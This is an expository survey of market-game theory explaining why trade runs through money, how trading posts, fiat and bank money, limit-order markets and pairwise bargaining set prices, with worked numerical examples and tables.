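In most economies, the list of permitted exchanges lets goods trade only for money. This looks wasteful, because someone who owns apples and wants pears has to sell the apples and then buy the pears, while joint clearing would let her offer apples for pears directly. Each list has its own clearing rule and prices, so is there a good reason to choose the one built around money?

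### Steps and totals

Dubey and colleagues compare lists by the number of steps, or rounds of trade, that a trader needs to turn one good into another, and by the number of market totals she needs to know to work out the rate between the two goods. A market total is the amount of one good that all traders together offer for another. For each list they take the worst pair of goods.

Suppose every good except money trades only against money. A trader who has apples and wants pears must then sell the apples for money and use the money to buy pears. The price of each fruit is the total money bid for it divided by the total amount offered, so the exchange rate between apples and pears depends on four totals.

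A cycle needs fewer totals to set an exchange rate. With four goods, let apples buy only bread, bread buy only cider, cider buy only dates, and dates buy only apples. Under joint clearing, the apples offered for bread must be worth as much as the bread on offer, and so on round the cycle, so every good has the same total value on offer. The rate between any two goods therefore depends only on the total amounts of those two goods offered. If traders offer 10 apples and 5 loaves, a loaf is worth two apples, however much cider and dates they offer. But someone with bread who wants apples must trade first for cider and then for dates, and with m goods the longest route takes m − 1 trades.

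Traders could also offer any good directly for any other, as in Shapley's windows model. Every exchange then takes one step, but with m goods, every exchange rate depends on all m(m − 1) totals of one good offered for another.

| Arrangement | Steps | Totals | Steps and totals with 22 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 2 | 4 | 2 and 4 |
| Cycle | m − 1 | 2 | 21 and 2 |
| All pairs | 1 | m(m − 1) | 1 and 462 |

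Dubey and colleagues prove that with more than three goods, every other list is worse than one of these three on at least one count and no better on the other. Most of the proof concerns lists that need at most four totals. Removing exchanges from a list, or merging certain neighbouring goods, never raises the number of totals, so only a few small lists need checking. Lists within the four-total limit can have only three shapes: a cycle, a cycle with one extra path across it, and several cycles that meet at a single good. The money arrangement has the last shape, with each cycle consisting of one good and money. All other lists within the limit take at least three steps, so any other list that takes two steps needs at least five totals.

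We can compare the three by giving each count a positive weight and adding them up, with the lowest score being best. Money scores lowest once there are enough goods, because its counts stay at 2 and 4 while each rival has a count that keeps growing. If steps get a weight of 10% and totals 90%, money scores 3.8 for any number of goods, while the cycle scores 3.8 with 21 goods and 3.9 with 22. With the weights reversed, money beats the all-pairs arrangement from five goods on. So money scores lowest with 22 or more goods whenever each count has a weight of at least 10%, and with six or more when the weights are equal.

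### What the counts leave out

The argument is very general because it assumes nothing about preferences or endowments except that traders dislike delay and complicated calculations. But it compares arrangements as a designer would, so it doesn't show that people who barter would switch to money, or that anyone would gain by switching alone.

Any good on the list could serve as money. Dubey and colleagues are deliberately neutral about the choice in their companion paper, which allows for a commodity or a fiat money, a token with no use except payment. They leave it to others to consider whether the money is durable, easy to carry and divide, and backed by a state.

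The number of totals is also a debatable measure of difficulty. It matters to a trader who has to predict a rate before she makes her offer. But if rates change little from day to day, she can use yesterday's, and trading under the all-pairs arrangement takes her no more effort than trading with money.

A clearing house could cut the number of steps by letting people sell apples and buy pears at the same time and settling only the difference. Dubey and colleagues reply that this removes the delay but adds bookkeeping, and that somebody must decide what happens when a trader can't cover what she owes.

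### Money between pairs of traders

In an older explanation of money, people meet and trade in pairs, without posts or an operator. Ross Starr developed it in 1972 and Joseph Ostroy in 1973, and they extended it together in 1974. They assumed that everyone already knows the competitive prices, and asked whether pairs of traders could carry out the competitive trades.

Suppose Ann has an apple and wants bread, Bob has a loaf and wants cider, and Carl has a bottle of cider and wants an apple. All three goods have the same price, and each pair meets once. No two of them want each other's goods, so nobody trades unless someone accepts a good in order to pass it on. If Ann and Bob meet first, Bob should take the apple, because he can give it to Carl for the cider. But if Bob has already met Carl, he would be left with an apple he doesn't want. Whether he should accept it depends on meetings that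 Ann may know nothing about.

If each of them also starts with a coin worth one unit of any good, Ann can pay Bob for the bread, Bob can pay Carl for the cider and Carl can pay Ann for the apple. The meetings can happen in any order, and everyone ends up with the good they wanted and one coin. Ostroy and Starr proved a general version in 1974. When each pair of traders meets only once, no rule based solely on what the two know about themselves can always complete the competitive trades, but a simple rule can if everyone starts with enough of one good to pay for all their purchases.

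In this account, a coin is a record that its owner has supplied something and not yet been repaid. Coins don't affect prices, which are already competitive before anyone meets to trade. How pairs might come to agree on prices while trading for money is a separate problem.

In 1989, Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright asked which good would become money without anyone choosing it. In their model, people live forever and meet at random. There are three goods and three types of people. Type 1 consumes good 1 and produces good 2, type 2 consumes good 2 and produces good 3, and type 3 consumes good 3 and produces good 1. Everyone can store one unit at a time, at a cost that depends on the good.

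Suppose good 1 is the cheapest to store. When a producer of good 3 meets a producer of good 1, the producer of good 3 will swap, although he has no use for good 1. He later trades it to a producer of good 2 for good 2, which he wants, so good 1 serves as money. A good that is expensive to store can circulate too. A producer of good 2 may accept good 3, even if it costs him more to keep, because the people who make good 1 always want it. Whether he does depends on storage costs, his patience and what he expects others to accept. A useless token will also circulate as long as everyone expects it to.

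This model explains what the counting argument leaves out, but it explains almost nothing about prices. People swap one unit for one unit, so the rate between any two goods is 1 by assumption. In later search models, each pair bargains over the amounts.

### Cash before purchase

Trading posts are better suited to studying how money affects prices. Traders there can't bid with the revenue from their own sales, a rule economists call a cash-in-advance constraint. The rule didn't affect the six traders, because the buyers started with only money and the sellers didn't want to buy anything. It does affect someone who sells one good to buy another.

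A market has many apple growers and equally many pear growers, all too small to affect a price. Each owns 2 units of their own fruit and some silver, which serves as money. Their utility is log(apples) + log(pears) + silver. In the competitive equilibrium, each fruit costs 1 unit of silver per unit. Each apple grower sells an apple and buys a pear, each pear grower does the reverse, and everybody ends with one unit of each fruit and the silver they started with.

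So nobody spends any silver on balance, but each grower needs a full unit to carry out the trades. If they have only 0.25 each, an apple grower can bid only 0.25 for pears. She also offers fewer apples, because she can only keep the revenue as silver, not spend it on more pears. At a price p, she sells until the marginal value of the apples she keeps equals p. If she sells q apples, this means 1/(2 − q) = p. The price also equals the silver bid divided by the fruit on offer, so p = 0.25/q. Together these give q = 0.4 and p = 0.625.

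| Silver per apple grower and per pear grower | Price of apples | Price of pears | Apple grower's final apples and pears | Pear grower's final apples and pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 1.6 |
| 1.75 and 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 | 1.6 and 1 | 0.4 and 1 |

In the second row, an apple grower would pay 2.5 units of silver for another pear, which costs only 0.625, but she has no silver left. Each grower is as badly off as if they had 0.8 of each fruit instead of 1. Apples and pears still trade one for one, as in the competitive equilibrium, and only the amounts traded differ.

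The last row shows what happens when there is enough silver in total but it is badly distributed. The two growers own 2 units between them, exactly what the competitive trades require. The apple growers buy all the pears they want and have 0.75 left over. The pear growers run out after spending 0.25. They earn 1 unit by selling pears, but it arrives too late to buy apples. The exchange rate between apples and pears now also differs from the competitive rate.

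Everyone here takes prices as given, so market power does not cause this. Replication therefore can't fix it, because copies of a grower who is short of money are short of money too. This is why Dubey and Shubik's replication theorem had to assume that traders have enough money. Credit could fix it: in the last row, each apple grower leaves idle the same 0.75 that a pear grower lacks, so an interest-free loan would restore the competitive allocation.

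### Two ways to pay

*The Unique Minimal Cash Flow Competitive Equilibrium* points out that any trading game with credit or fiat money needs rules for default if a borrower might be unable to pay. The game needs these rules even if nobody defaults in equilibrium, just as it needs rules for any other departure from equilibrium.

*Noncooperative Exchange With a Continuum of Traders* (Dubey and Shapley, 1977) presents two models, one in which traders use fiat money and may borrow and go bankrupt, and one in which they use a commodity money and can't borrow. Both have a continuum of traders, which removes market power and isolates the effects of the payment system.

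In the fiat model, later published in *Noncooperative general exchange with a continuum of traders* (1994), traders create as much paper money as they like and settle up when trading ends. An overdraft penalty lowers the utility of anyone who has spent more than they earned. If there were no penalty, everyone would bid without limit and the money would buy nothing.

Suppose the growers have no silver and bid in notes they print themselves, with a penalty of 0.5 units of utility for each note of overdraft. If both fruits cost 1 note, a grower who already has one of each gains about 1 unit of utility per extra note she spends, so she and everyone else overspend. If both fruits cost 2 notes, an extra note buys half as much fruit and adds only 0.5 units, which just offsets the penalty, so she has no reason to overspend. Each grower then sells one fruit for 2 notes and buys one for 2 notes, which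 produces the competitive allocation.

The same happens at any price above 2. The penalty sets a minimum price level but doesn't determine the actual level, just as in Walras's system, where only relative prices matter. If the growers differed, they would also need different penalties, or one harsh enough to deter the person most tempted to overspend.

A penalty for overdrafts is enough to settle everyone's accounts, because the posts pay out exactly the notes they take in. If somebody ended with an overdraft, somebody else would end with spare notes. Spare notes are useless after trading ends, so whoever held them would have done better to spend them on fruit.

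Commodity money needs neither penalties nor a central clearing house, since a trader can only bid silver she has, but she must have enough silver for her purchases. Dubey and Shapley consider three versions, in which traders may both buy and sell a good, may do only one of the two, or must sell everything they own. The last version requires the most silver. Each fruit grower would have to buy back one of her own fruits as well as buy the other kind, so she would need 2 units of silver instead of 1. Dubey and colleagues conclude in their summary of this work that whether Nash equilibria match the competitive ones depends on the distribution and desirability of a commodity money, or on the availability of fiat money and the harshness of the penalties.

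### Why a worthless token has value

Overdraft penalties give traders a reason to avoid ending up in debt, but they don't explain why someone who already owns banknotes can buy anything with them. If the world has a last day, nobody wants to be holding banknotes at the end of it, so nobody will sell goods for them that day. Then nobody will accept them the day before, and so on back to the start. Economists call this the Hahn problem, after Frank Hahn. It arises even with only one round of trade.

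In Kiyotaki and Wright's model people live for ever, so there is no last day on which money becomes worthless. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2024), in *Monies and Inflation in a Finite Horizon Model*, review ways to give money value when there is a last day. One is to assume that people like banknotes for their own sake, but then the assumed liking practically sets the price level. Another, which goes back to Abba Lerner, is to have the government collect taxes in its own money, but this requires the tax bill to equal the stock of money, which is implausible. A third is to oblige everyone to sell all they own, so that there is always something to buy. Dubey and Geanakoplos object that with any cost of trading, nobody would willingly sell a good and buy it straight back.

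Dubey and Geanakoplos's own solution is a bank that lends banknotes and can enforce repayment. They credit Martin Shubik and Charles Wilson with first putting a bank into a general equilibrium model, in 1977, though that model covered only an example and gave traders no money of their own. Dubey and Geanakoplos distinguish two kinds of money, whose notes look identical. Outside money belongs to traders free of debt, for instance because a government once gave it to them. Inside money comes from the bank and creates a debt at least as large.

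Each trader borrows before the posts open, then buys and sells, and repays from her sales. Let M be the amount the bank lends, m the outside money and r the interest rate. At the end, nobody wants to keep any notes, so traders use all of them to repay the bank. The bank can't receive more than exists, and nobody may default. The debt (1 + r)M must therefore equal all the money there is, M + m, which gives

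r = m/M

The interest rate depends only on the two stocks of money, and not on tastes or goods.

In their example, two traders have utility log(good 1) + log(good 2). One starts with 3 units of good 1 and 1 unit of good 2, and the other with the reverse. Each represents a large group, so they take prices as given. In the competitive equilibrium, each sells 1 unit and ends with 2 of each good. If each trader also has 1 dollar of outside money and the bank lends 20 dollars in total, the interest rate is 10%. Each borrows 10 dollars, adds her own, spends 11 on the good she has less of and earns 11 from the good she sells. She then owes the bank 11, so her own dollar has gone to pay the interest. Sellers are willing to accept dollars because everyone needs them to pay the bank.

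At 10% interest, a trader must sell $1.10 of goods to repay each dollar she borrows and spends. She therefore stops trading when another unit of the good she buys is worth only 10% more to her than a unit of the good she sells. If each trader sells t units and the interest rate is r, this condition is (3 − t)/(1 + t) = 1 + r, so t = (2 − r)/(2 + r). The traders spend all the money, M + m, on 2t units, so the price of each good is (M + m)/(2t).

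| Outside money (m) | Bank lending (M) | Interest rate | Units each trader sells | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 0.90 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 38 | 5% | 0.95 | 21.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 0.33 | 60 |
| 38 | 20 | 190% | 0.03 | 1,131 |

The second and third rows have the same total of 40 dollars but very different results. More lending lowers the interest rate and brings trade closer to the competitive amount, although it also raises prices. Giving people money raises the interest rate, so trade shrinks while spending grows, and prices rise much faster. As m approaches twice M, trade vanishes and the price goes to infinity, which Dubey and Geanakoplos take as a model of hyperinflation. Increasing both kinds of money in the same proportion changes only the price level.

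The limit of twice M comes from how much the traders have to gain. Suppose only 1/(1 + γ) of every shipment arrives. The gains to trade are the largest γ at which people still want to trade. Each trader in the example at first values the good she lacks three times as highly as the one she has plenty of, so she gains from trade as long as more than a third arrives, and γ is 2. Dubey and Geanakoplos prove that an equilibrium in which money has value exists whenever γ exceeds m/M. If each person's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each good, no such equilibrium exists unless γ exceeds m/M. In particular, if the endowments are already efficient, money is worthless, whatever the bank does.

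The proof sets each price by the trading-post formula, money spent divided by goods sold. Arrow and Debreu's price player wouldn't work here, because people can spend their outside money as well as the value of their goods, so the total value of excess demand need not be zero. The proof first requires everyone to sell a small fraction ε of what they own, which guarantees that money buys something, and then lets ε shrink to zero. If prices went to infinity as ε shrank, trade would vanish in the limit, and an interest rate of m/M would have to be enough to stop everyone from trading. When γ is above m/M, that rate is too low to do so, so prices stay bounded.

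As bank lending grows without limit, the interest rate falls to zero and the allocation approaches the competitive one. With no outside money, the interest rate is zero and the allocation is competitive, but the price level is again undetermined, since traders can borrow notes and return some of them unspent. So enforceable debts give fiat money its value, and outside money determines that value but prevents some trade.

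The theorem assumes that purchases require cash and that the bank can always collect. It also concerns equilibria with finite prices. At an actual trading post, it is still a Nash equilibrium for nobody to trade, and then nobody has a reason to borrow.

### Money along a path of trades

When people trade only once, the interest rate leaves some gains from trade unused. They could capture more of these gains by trading again from their new holdings. Giraud and Tsomocos (2010), in *Nominal Uniqueness and Money Non-neutrality in the Limit-Price Exchange Process*, study traders who do this continuously. At every instant, traders borrow from a central bank, trade a tiny amount through a clearing house that accepts limit orders, and repay. They try to raise their utility as fast as possible, without planning ahead. The bank pays its interest income back to them as dividends an instant later, so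 the stock of outside money never runs out.

Their main uniqueness result is that a given starting point and monetary policy typically lead to only one path of trades and prices, including the price level as well as relative prices. There are two kinds of exception. The theorem doesn't cover some combinations of tastes and policies, though it covers others arbitrarily close to them. The path is also smooth only within certain regions, and at the boundaries between them it may bend sharply or, occasionally, could continue in more than one way. The theorem also requires outside money in circulation. Giraud and Orntangar, in *Monetary Policy under Finite Speed of Trades and Myopia*, reach a similar conclusion when trade takes place in separate rounds.

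This is much stronger than any result available for trading posts, where wash sales alone can produce a range of equilibria, but some of its strength comes from the clearing house's rules. The clearing house divides trades proportionally when several divisions are possible, chooses the largest volume of trade, and then sets the highest price level that traders' cash allows. A clearing house with different rules could set a different price level from the same orders.

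Trade can stop for three reasons. People may have no gains from trade left, they may be so pessimistic that they put nothing on the market, or the interest rate may exceed the gains that remain. In the last case the economy is stuck at an inefficient allocation, a situation Giraud and Tsomocos call a liquidity trap.

The trap becomes more likely as trade goes on, because each trade uses up some of the gains. The two traders with 3 units of one good and 1 of the other start with gains of 200%. With 2 dollars of outside money in use and 2 of bank lending, the interest rate is 100%, so they stop after exchanging a third of a unit each, because the remaining gains have also fallen to 100%. For them to exchange 0.9 units each, the bank has to raise its lending to 20 dollars. Giraud and Tsomocos prove that trade leads to an efficient allocation if bank money grows fast enough to keep the interest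 rate below the remaining gains. How fast it must grow depends on those gains and on what people expect.

An efficient allocation need not be the competitive one for the original endowments, because prices change along the path. Walras's pledges were meant to avoid this problem. Expectations also affect where the path ends. In one of Giraud and Tsomocos's examples, one side starts with 1 unit of the first good and 4 of the second, and the other side with the reverse. If the first side expects the second good to become more expensive and holds some of it back, the good's price is higher than it would otherwise have been, and that side ends up with a better bundle.

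## Limit orders: traders who name prices as well as quantities

A seller at a trading post can hold back part of her stock and still count on the buyers' money, because the buyers have committed it without naming a price. This is why the six traders trade at a price of 9/7 instead of the competitive price of 1. Limit orders remove this advantage, because buyers who set a maximum price won't pay more just because a seller has brought less.

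### How a market matches orders

In a market with limit orders, which economists call a double auction, the operator ranks buyers from the highest bid down and sellers from the lowest asking price up. The operator then matches them as long as the next buyer bids at least what the next seller asks.

Suppose Ann offers half a unit at a price of 0.9 per unit and Beth offers another half at 1.1. Four buyers each want a quarter of a unit and bid 1.2, 1.15, 1 and 0.8 per unit. Ann sells to the two highest bidders. Trade then stops, because the third buyer bids less than Beth asks.

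The operator still has to decide who pays what. In *Price-Quantity Strategic Market Games* (Dubey, 1982), buyers pay the prices they bid and sellers receive the prices they asked. The two buyers pay 1.2 and 1.15 per unit, Ann gets 0.9, and the difference leaves the economy. *Order-Driven Markets are Almost Competitive* (Ritzberger, 2015) instead sets one price for all buyers and one for all sellers, as electronic stock exchanges generally do. Both buyers pay the lowest successful bid, 1.15, and every successful seller gets the highest successful asking price, 0.9.

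### Undercutting

Suppose the six traders use Dubey's rule and place orders that reproduce the trading-post outcome. Each seller offers 1/3 of a unit at 9/7, and each buyer bids 9/7 for 1/6 of a unit. One seller can now ask 1.28 for half a unit. The buyers take all of it before buying from her rival, whose sales fall to 1/6. She ends up with 0.5 of the good and 0.64 of money instead of 0.667 and 0.429, which benefits her as much as having about 6% more of both than before. A buyer could likewise gain by outbidding the other buyers, since he wants 0.194 units at 9/7 and gets only 0.167.

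At any common price p, the two sellers want to sell 1 unit in total and the four buyers want to buy 1/p units in total. If p is above 1, at least one seller sells less than she wants and can take business from the other by lowering her price slightly. If p is below 1, some buyer gets less than he wants and can outbid another. Everyone trades as much as they want only at p = 1.

A seller can't push the price up from 1 either. If she offers a third of a unit, as she would at the trading post, instead of a half, the buyers' limit price is still 1 and she sells less.

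Dubey proved that the Nash equilibria of his game coincide with the competitive equilibria. According to *Perfect Competition in a Bilateral Monopoly* (Dubey and Sondermann, 2003), this requires at least two active buyers and two active sellers of each good. It doesn't require many traders, so the six traders reach in one step the price that trading posts only approach as traders are replicated.

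Dubey also proved that these equilibria are strong, meaning that no group can make all its members better off by changing its orders while everyone else's stay fixed. If both sellers agree to ask 1.2, they sell nothing, because the buyers have bid only 1. At the trading post, the same two sellers could raise the price by agreeing to offer less. This protection depends on the buyers' orders staying fixed, and buyers who expected a cartel might bid more.

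It is still an equilibrium for no one to trade. If sellers ask absurdly high prices and buyers bid absurdly low ones, no trader acting alone can start trade on terms they would accept.

### One seller and one buyer

Undercutting needs a rival, so limit orders need not lead to the competitive trade when there is only one seller and one buyer. Suppose the seller owns 1 unit of the good, the buyer owns 1 unit of money, and both have the utility function log(good) + log(money). The competitive trade is half a unit at a price of 1. But if the seller offers 0.1 units at a price of 1 and the buyer bids for 0.1 units at the same price, neither gains by changing only their own order. The buyer would pay up to 9 per unit for slightly more, but no more is for sale, and the seller would like to sell more, but the buyer hasn't ordered it. Trading 0.25 units at a price of 2 is also an equilibrium, and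 so is trading 0.5 units at a price of 0.5.

Dubey and Sondermann report that, in this case, every outcome the rules allow can be an equilibrium if neither trader would be better off not trading. The rules exclude outcomes in which someone trades more than they want at the going price, because either trader can always cut their own order.

Dubey and Sondermann found that restricting the orders removes this whole range. Each trader must submit a schedule with a price for every successive bit of the good. As the quantity increases, a seller's prices can't fall and a buyer's can't rise. The schedules must also be smooth, with no jumps or kinks. Every equilibrium in which all goods trade is then competitive, even with one buyer and one seller.

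In the model, each good has its own market, and traders pay in a unit of account that nobody owns at the start. Everyone must cover their purchases with their sales, and the operator punishes those who don't.

**All trade takes place at one price.** Trade in a good stops where the combined supply and demand schedules cross, at a price p. Buyers pay the prices on their own schedules, which are at least p for everything they buy, and sellers receive the prices on theirs, which are at most p. Buyers therefore pay at least as much in total as sellers receive. If they paid more, someone would have overspent, which nobody does in equilibrium because not trading is better than being punished. Every unit therefore sells at exactly p, so both schedules are flat up to the amount traded.

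**A little more trade costs the same price.** A lone buyer who wants more than the current amount T has to raise his bid for every unit he buys. Let S(x) be the price at which the seller is willing to supply the last bit of x units. Buying x units costs him x·S(x), so a little more costs

S(x) + x·S′(x)

per unit, where S′(x) is the slope of the schedule. The second term is his market power, because it measures how much his own demand raises the price of everything else he buys. But the schedule is flat up to T and has no kink there, so S′(T) is zero and the extra cost per unit is exactly p. A lone seller can sell a little more at p for the same reason.

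**Each trader's bundle is the best she can afford at p.** Near her current bundle, the bundles a trader could reach by changing her schedules form a smooth surface that lies almost exactly along the set of bundles she could afford at p. If she preferred another bundle in that set, then with the usual preferences a small step towards it would also be an improvement, and so would some reachable bundle close enough to that step. She would already have changed her schedules to get it. Every trader therefore has her best affordable bundle at prices that clear the markets, which is a competitive equilibrium.

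The equilibrium with 0.1 units shows why smoothness matters. Suppose the seller's schedule has to continue beyond 0.1 units and rises as 1 + 10(q − 0.1)². The buyer can now get 0.11 units by bidding 1.001 per unit. This raises his total payment by about 0.0101, and the extra 0.01 units are worth almost nine times that to him, so the old outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

Conversely, every competitive equilibrium is an equilibrium of the game. Each trader bids or asks the competitive price for the full amount he trades in that equilibrium and offers slightly worse terms beyond it. These schedules don't reveal anyone's tastes. Each buyer in the six-trader example would pay far more than 1 for his first tenth of a unit, but he offers 1 for all of it because he has to pay what he bids.

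The theorem is fragile in one respect, because a smooth schedule can still bend arbitrarily sharply. If the 10 in the seller's schedule becomes 10,000, the buyer's best response gives him a gain worth less than 1% more of both goods, while the competitive outcome would give him a gain worth 67% more of both. A buyer who ignored such small gains would stay at 0.1 units. Dubey and Sondermann suggest that an auction designer can make the market more efficient by reducing the price jumps in traders' orders. The example shows that the designer would also have to limit how steeply schedules can rise.

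### A market maker who never trades

The second step also assumes that somebody can deliver the extra goods. Suppose the seller's utility is 0.1 × good + money, so she sells her whole unit at any price above 0.1, and the buyer now has 2 units of money. The competitive price is 1. If they trade the whole unit at 0.5, the buyer would like a second unit, but none exists. The seller can't get a higher price either, because the buyer has offered at most 0.5. So 0.5 would be an equilibrium price, although it is half the competitive price.

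Dubey and Sondermann add a market maker with a tiny stock of every good. Sellers must back their orders with collateral. If a seller can't deliver what she offered in her schedule, she loses the collateral and the market maker adds his stock to the sale. The buyer can then get slightly more than 1 unit by raising his bid, so 0.5 is no longer an equilibrium price.

In equilibrium, everybody delivers and the market maker does nothing. He only affects what traders expect to happen if they change their orders. The outside agency that seeds the trading posts is more intrusive, because it trades in every altered game and the equilibrium changes with the size of its stock. Dubey and Sondermann compare their market maker to a broker who keeps a few shares in case the seller a client bought from fails to deliver. They don't need the market maker if everybody would rather keep their endowment than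 end up with none of some good, because sellers then always have something left to deliver.

### Orders without a price to undercut

Jean-François Mertens's *The limit-price mechanism* (1996) extends Shapley's joint clearing of all goods to limit orders, which let traders set a minimum rate for each offer. Dubey and Sondermann point out that the extended game keeps every equilibrium of Shapley's original game and has many equilibria that are not competitive.

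With one good and money, Shapley's game is the trading post, so the six traders can still end up at a price of 9/7 under Mertens's rules. Suppose the buyers together offer 6/7 of money at any price, and one seller offers 1/3 of a unit at any price. The other seller can't undercut an order that has no minimum price. If she sells q units, the price is (6/7)/(1/3 + q) whether or not she names a limit, so she faces the same choice as at the trading post and again offers 1/3. Naming prices therefore helps only if the others name them too. Under Dubey's rule they do, because a buyer willing to pay any price would have to pay it.

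Mertens wanted a well-defined market for a wide range of orders, including orders that link several goods. He was not trying to reproduce competitive equilibrium, as Dubey and Sondermann acknowledge. Liao's *A Market Game with Symmetric Limit Orders* (2016) gets closer to competitive prices with many goods by using a different kind of limit order, whose rules produce one consistent set of prices for any orders. The symmetric equilibria match the price-taking ones under three conditions that ensure enough trade in each market.

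### Games built to be competitive

The games that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1979 and David Schmeidler in 1980 reach competitive equilibria more directly. In Schmeidler's game, each trader announces prices and the trade they want at those prices. Traders who announce the same prices form a group. The operator adds up the group's requested trades, divides any imbalance equally among its members and carries out the adjusted trades.

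Suppose all six traders announce a price of 1, the sellers each ask to sell 0.5 units and the buyers each ask for 0.25. These requests balance, so everyone gets what they asked for. If one buyer asks for 0.43 instead, the group is short by 0.18 units, and each of the six gives up 0.03. That buyer ends up with 0.4 units at a price of 1, and the other five have supplied the extra 0.15 without agreeing to it. Any trader can get any amount at the announced price this way. Schmeidler's rules therefore enforce the price-taking that Arrow and Debreu assumed, but no one would recognise them as a market. A buyer who asks for a million units would leave the others owing goods they don't have.

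According to Dubey and Sondermann, games of this kind need at least three traders and an economy where everyone ends up with some of every good. The second requirement reflects a limit that the economist Eric Maskin discovered for any game that hands out only goods that exist.

To see why, suppose a seller owns the only unit of a good, values it at 0.1, and faces one of two possible buyers. The first would pay 1.5 per unit for anything up to one unit and almost nothing beyond that, so any price between 0.1 and 1.5 is competitive. The second would pay 1.5 per unit for any amount, so only 1.5 is competitive, because at any lower price he would want more than exists. But the two buyers have the same preferences over every bundle the game could give them, so they would play it the same way. A game that allows a price of 1 with the first buyer must therefore allow it with the second, where it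 isn't competitive. Dubey and Sondermann's market maker avoids the limit because he can supply slightly more than one unit, and only the second buyer would pay much for the extra amount.

### Are limit orders designed to give the answer?

One can fairly object that Schmeidler's game is competitive because he built price-taking into its rules. Dubey's game is easier to defend, since exchanges do rank orders by price and traders there do try to beat each other's quotes. But Benassy (1986), in *On Competitive Market Mechanisms*, found that in games where traders set prices and quantities, competitive equilibria may require rules that let the outcome jump. Undercutting depends on such a jump, as when a price cut of less than 0.01 raised the seller's sales from 1/3 to 1/2.

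Real exchanges weaken the jump by requiring prices to be multiples of a minimum step, or tick. Suppose the tick is 0.01, both sellers ask 1.10 and they share the buyers equally. Each sells 0.455 units and receives 0.5 units of money. If one of them cuts her price to 1.09, she sells half a unit and receives 0.545, which leaves her very slightly worse off. A seller who already sells nearly as much as she wants gains little from taking her rival's customers, so under Dubey's payment rule a tick of 1% can keep the price 10% above the competitive one.

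Under Ritzberger's payment rule, a seller who undercuts her rival still receives the rival's higher price, as long as the rival also sells something. But the rule allows other equilibria. Suppose one of the two sellers offers half a unit at any price, the other offers 0.278 units at 9/7, and each of the four buyers bids 9/7 for 0.194 units. The first seller sells as much as she wants at 9/7. The second would like to sell more, but the buyers have ordered no more and she can't undercut an order with no minimum price. This is an equilibrium at the trading-post price, although more of the good is traded than at the trading post.

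Ritzberger proves that the competitive outcome is always an equilibrium under his rules, however few traders there are, and that any other equilibrium is close to it if each trader is small. In equilibrium, at most one trader on each side trades less than they want at the going price. The price therefore stays within the range of competitive prices that would result from removing any one trader. In the six-trader example, removing a seller would raise the competitive price to 2, and removing a buyer would lower it to 0.75. With ten copies of each trader, the range narrows to 0.975 to 1.053. The other equilibria disappear if at least two buyers bid the market price and at least two sellers ask it, a condition Ritzberger takes from a 1984 paper by Leo Simon.

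The defence is much weaker for Dubey and Sondermann's theorem. Exchanges accept separate orders at separate prices, not smooth schedules, and Dubey and Sondermann say in an earlier version of their paper that they are prescribing a mechanism rather than describing an actual process. Ritzberger's model is closer to an exchange, but it also leaves out ticks and fees. Its traders place all their orders at once, whereas most electronic exchanges fill orders at the same price in order of arrival.

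All these results also assume that traders know what the good is worth to them. On a stock exchange, other people may know more about a share's future, and a high price may signal good news. A trader might then want to buy when the price is high and sell when it is low. She can't do this with limit orders, because her offer to buy at a high price and her offer to sell at a low price would be matched with each other. Ritzberger proves that when competitive trade would require such orders, every equilibrium is some distance from the competitive outcome. In *On Competitive Nonlinear Pricing*, Attar, Mariotti and Salanié find that when dealers post limit orders to trade with one better-informed customer, equilibria in which the dealers don't randomise exist only in exceptional cases.

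## Bargaining in pairs: prices without a marketplace

Trading posts, clearing houses and exchanges all need an operator who collects everyone's orders. People who sell houses, used cars or their own labour mostly trade without one. They meet somebody, haggle, and either agree or look for another partner, so different pairs can agree on different prices. In the 1980s economists began to ask whether the chance to try another partner is enough to bring these prices together, and whether they come together at the competitive price.

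### The value of waiting

*Equilibrium in a Market with Sequential Bargaining* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1985) studies a market where each seller has one unit of a good that she values at 0 and each buyer wants one unit, which he values at 1. Buyers and sellers meet at random. When a buyer and a seller meet, one of them, chosen at random, names a price, and the other accepts or refuses. Those who trade leave, and a new buyer and a new seller replace them, so the numbers of buyers and sellers stay constant. Traders lose by waiting, because a gain tomorrow is worth only δ times the same gain today, with δ below 1.

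In their model, two people who disagree keep bargaining until one of them meets someone else. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) uses a simpler version in which a refusal ends the meeting. The price has the same limit in both versions.

Let α be a seller's chance of meeting a buyer on a given day, and β a buyer's chance of meeting a seller. Let V be the expected gain of a seller in the market, and W that of a buyer. A buyer who refuses a price keeps his place in the market, which is worth δW to him today. He will therefore accept at most 1 − δW, and a seller who names the price asks for that amount. By the same reasoning, a buyer who names the price offers δV.

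If they trade, the two together gain 1 − δV − δW more than they would by waiting, and whoever names the price takes all of this. Each of them names it half the time, so

(1 − δ)V = (α/2)(1 − δV − δW)

(1 − δ)W = (β/2)(1 − δV − δW)

Dividing one equation by the other gives V/W = α/β. As δ approaches 1, the left-hand sides shrink to zero, so V + W approaches 1. The seller's share V and every price in the market therefore approach α/(α + β).

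If there are two buyers for each seller, each seller meets a partner twice as often as each buyer does, because every meeting involves one buyer and one seller. The price then approaches 2/3. The table assumes that every seller meets a buyer every day.

| Value today of a gain of 1 tomorrow (δ) | Price a seller asks | Price a buyer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 0.710 | 0.581 |
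| 0.99 | 0.671 | 0.658 |
| 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.666 |

When traders lose almost nothing by waiting, they all trade at nearly the same price without seeing one another's prices. But that price seems to differ from the competitive one. With two buyers for every unit on sale, an auctioneer would raise the price to 1, where buyers no longer care whether they buy. In Rubinstein and Wolinsky's market, a buyer can refuse to pay 1 because he will probably meet another seller soon.

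### Who belongs in supply and demand

Douglas Gale replied in 1987, in *Limit Theorems for Markets with Sequential Bargaining*, that this comparison uses the wrong supply and demand. It counts the stock of people present at a given moment, most of whom were also there the day before, but the market has to clear the flow of people entering it. In Rubinstein and Wolinsky's market, one buyer and one seller enter for each pair that leaves, so supply equals demand at every price between 0 and 1, and 2/3 is a competitive price by this measure.

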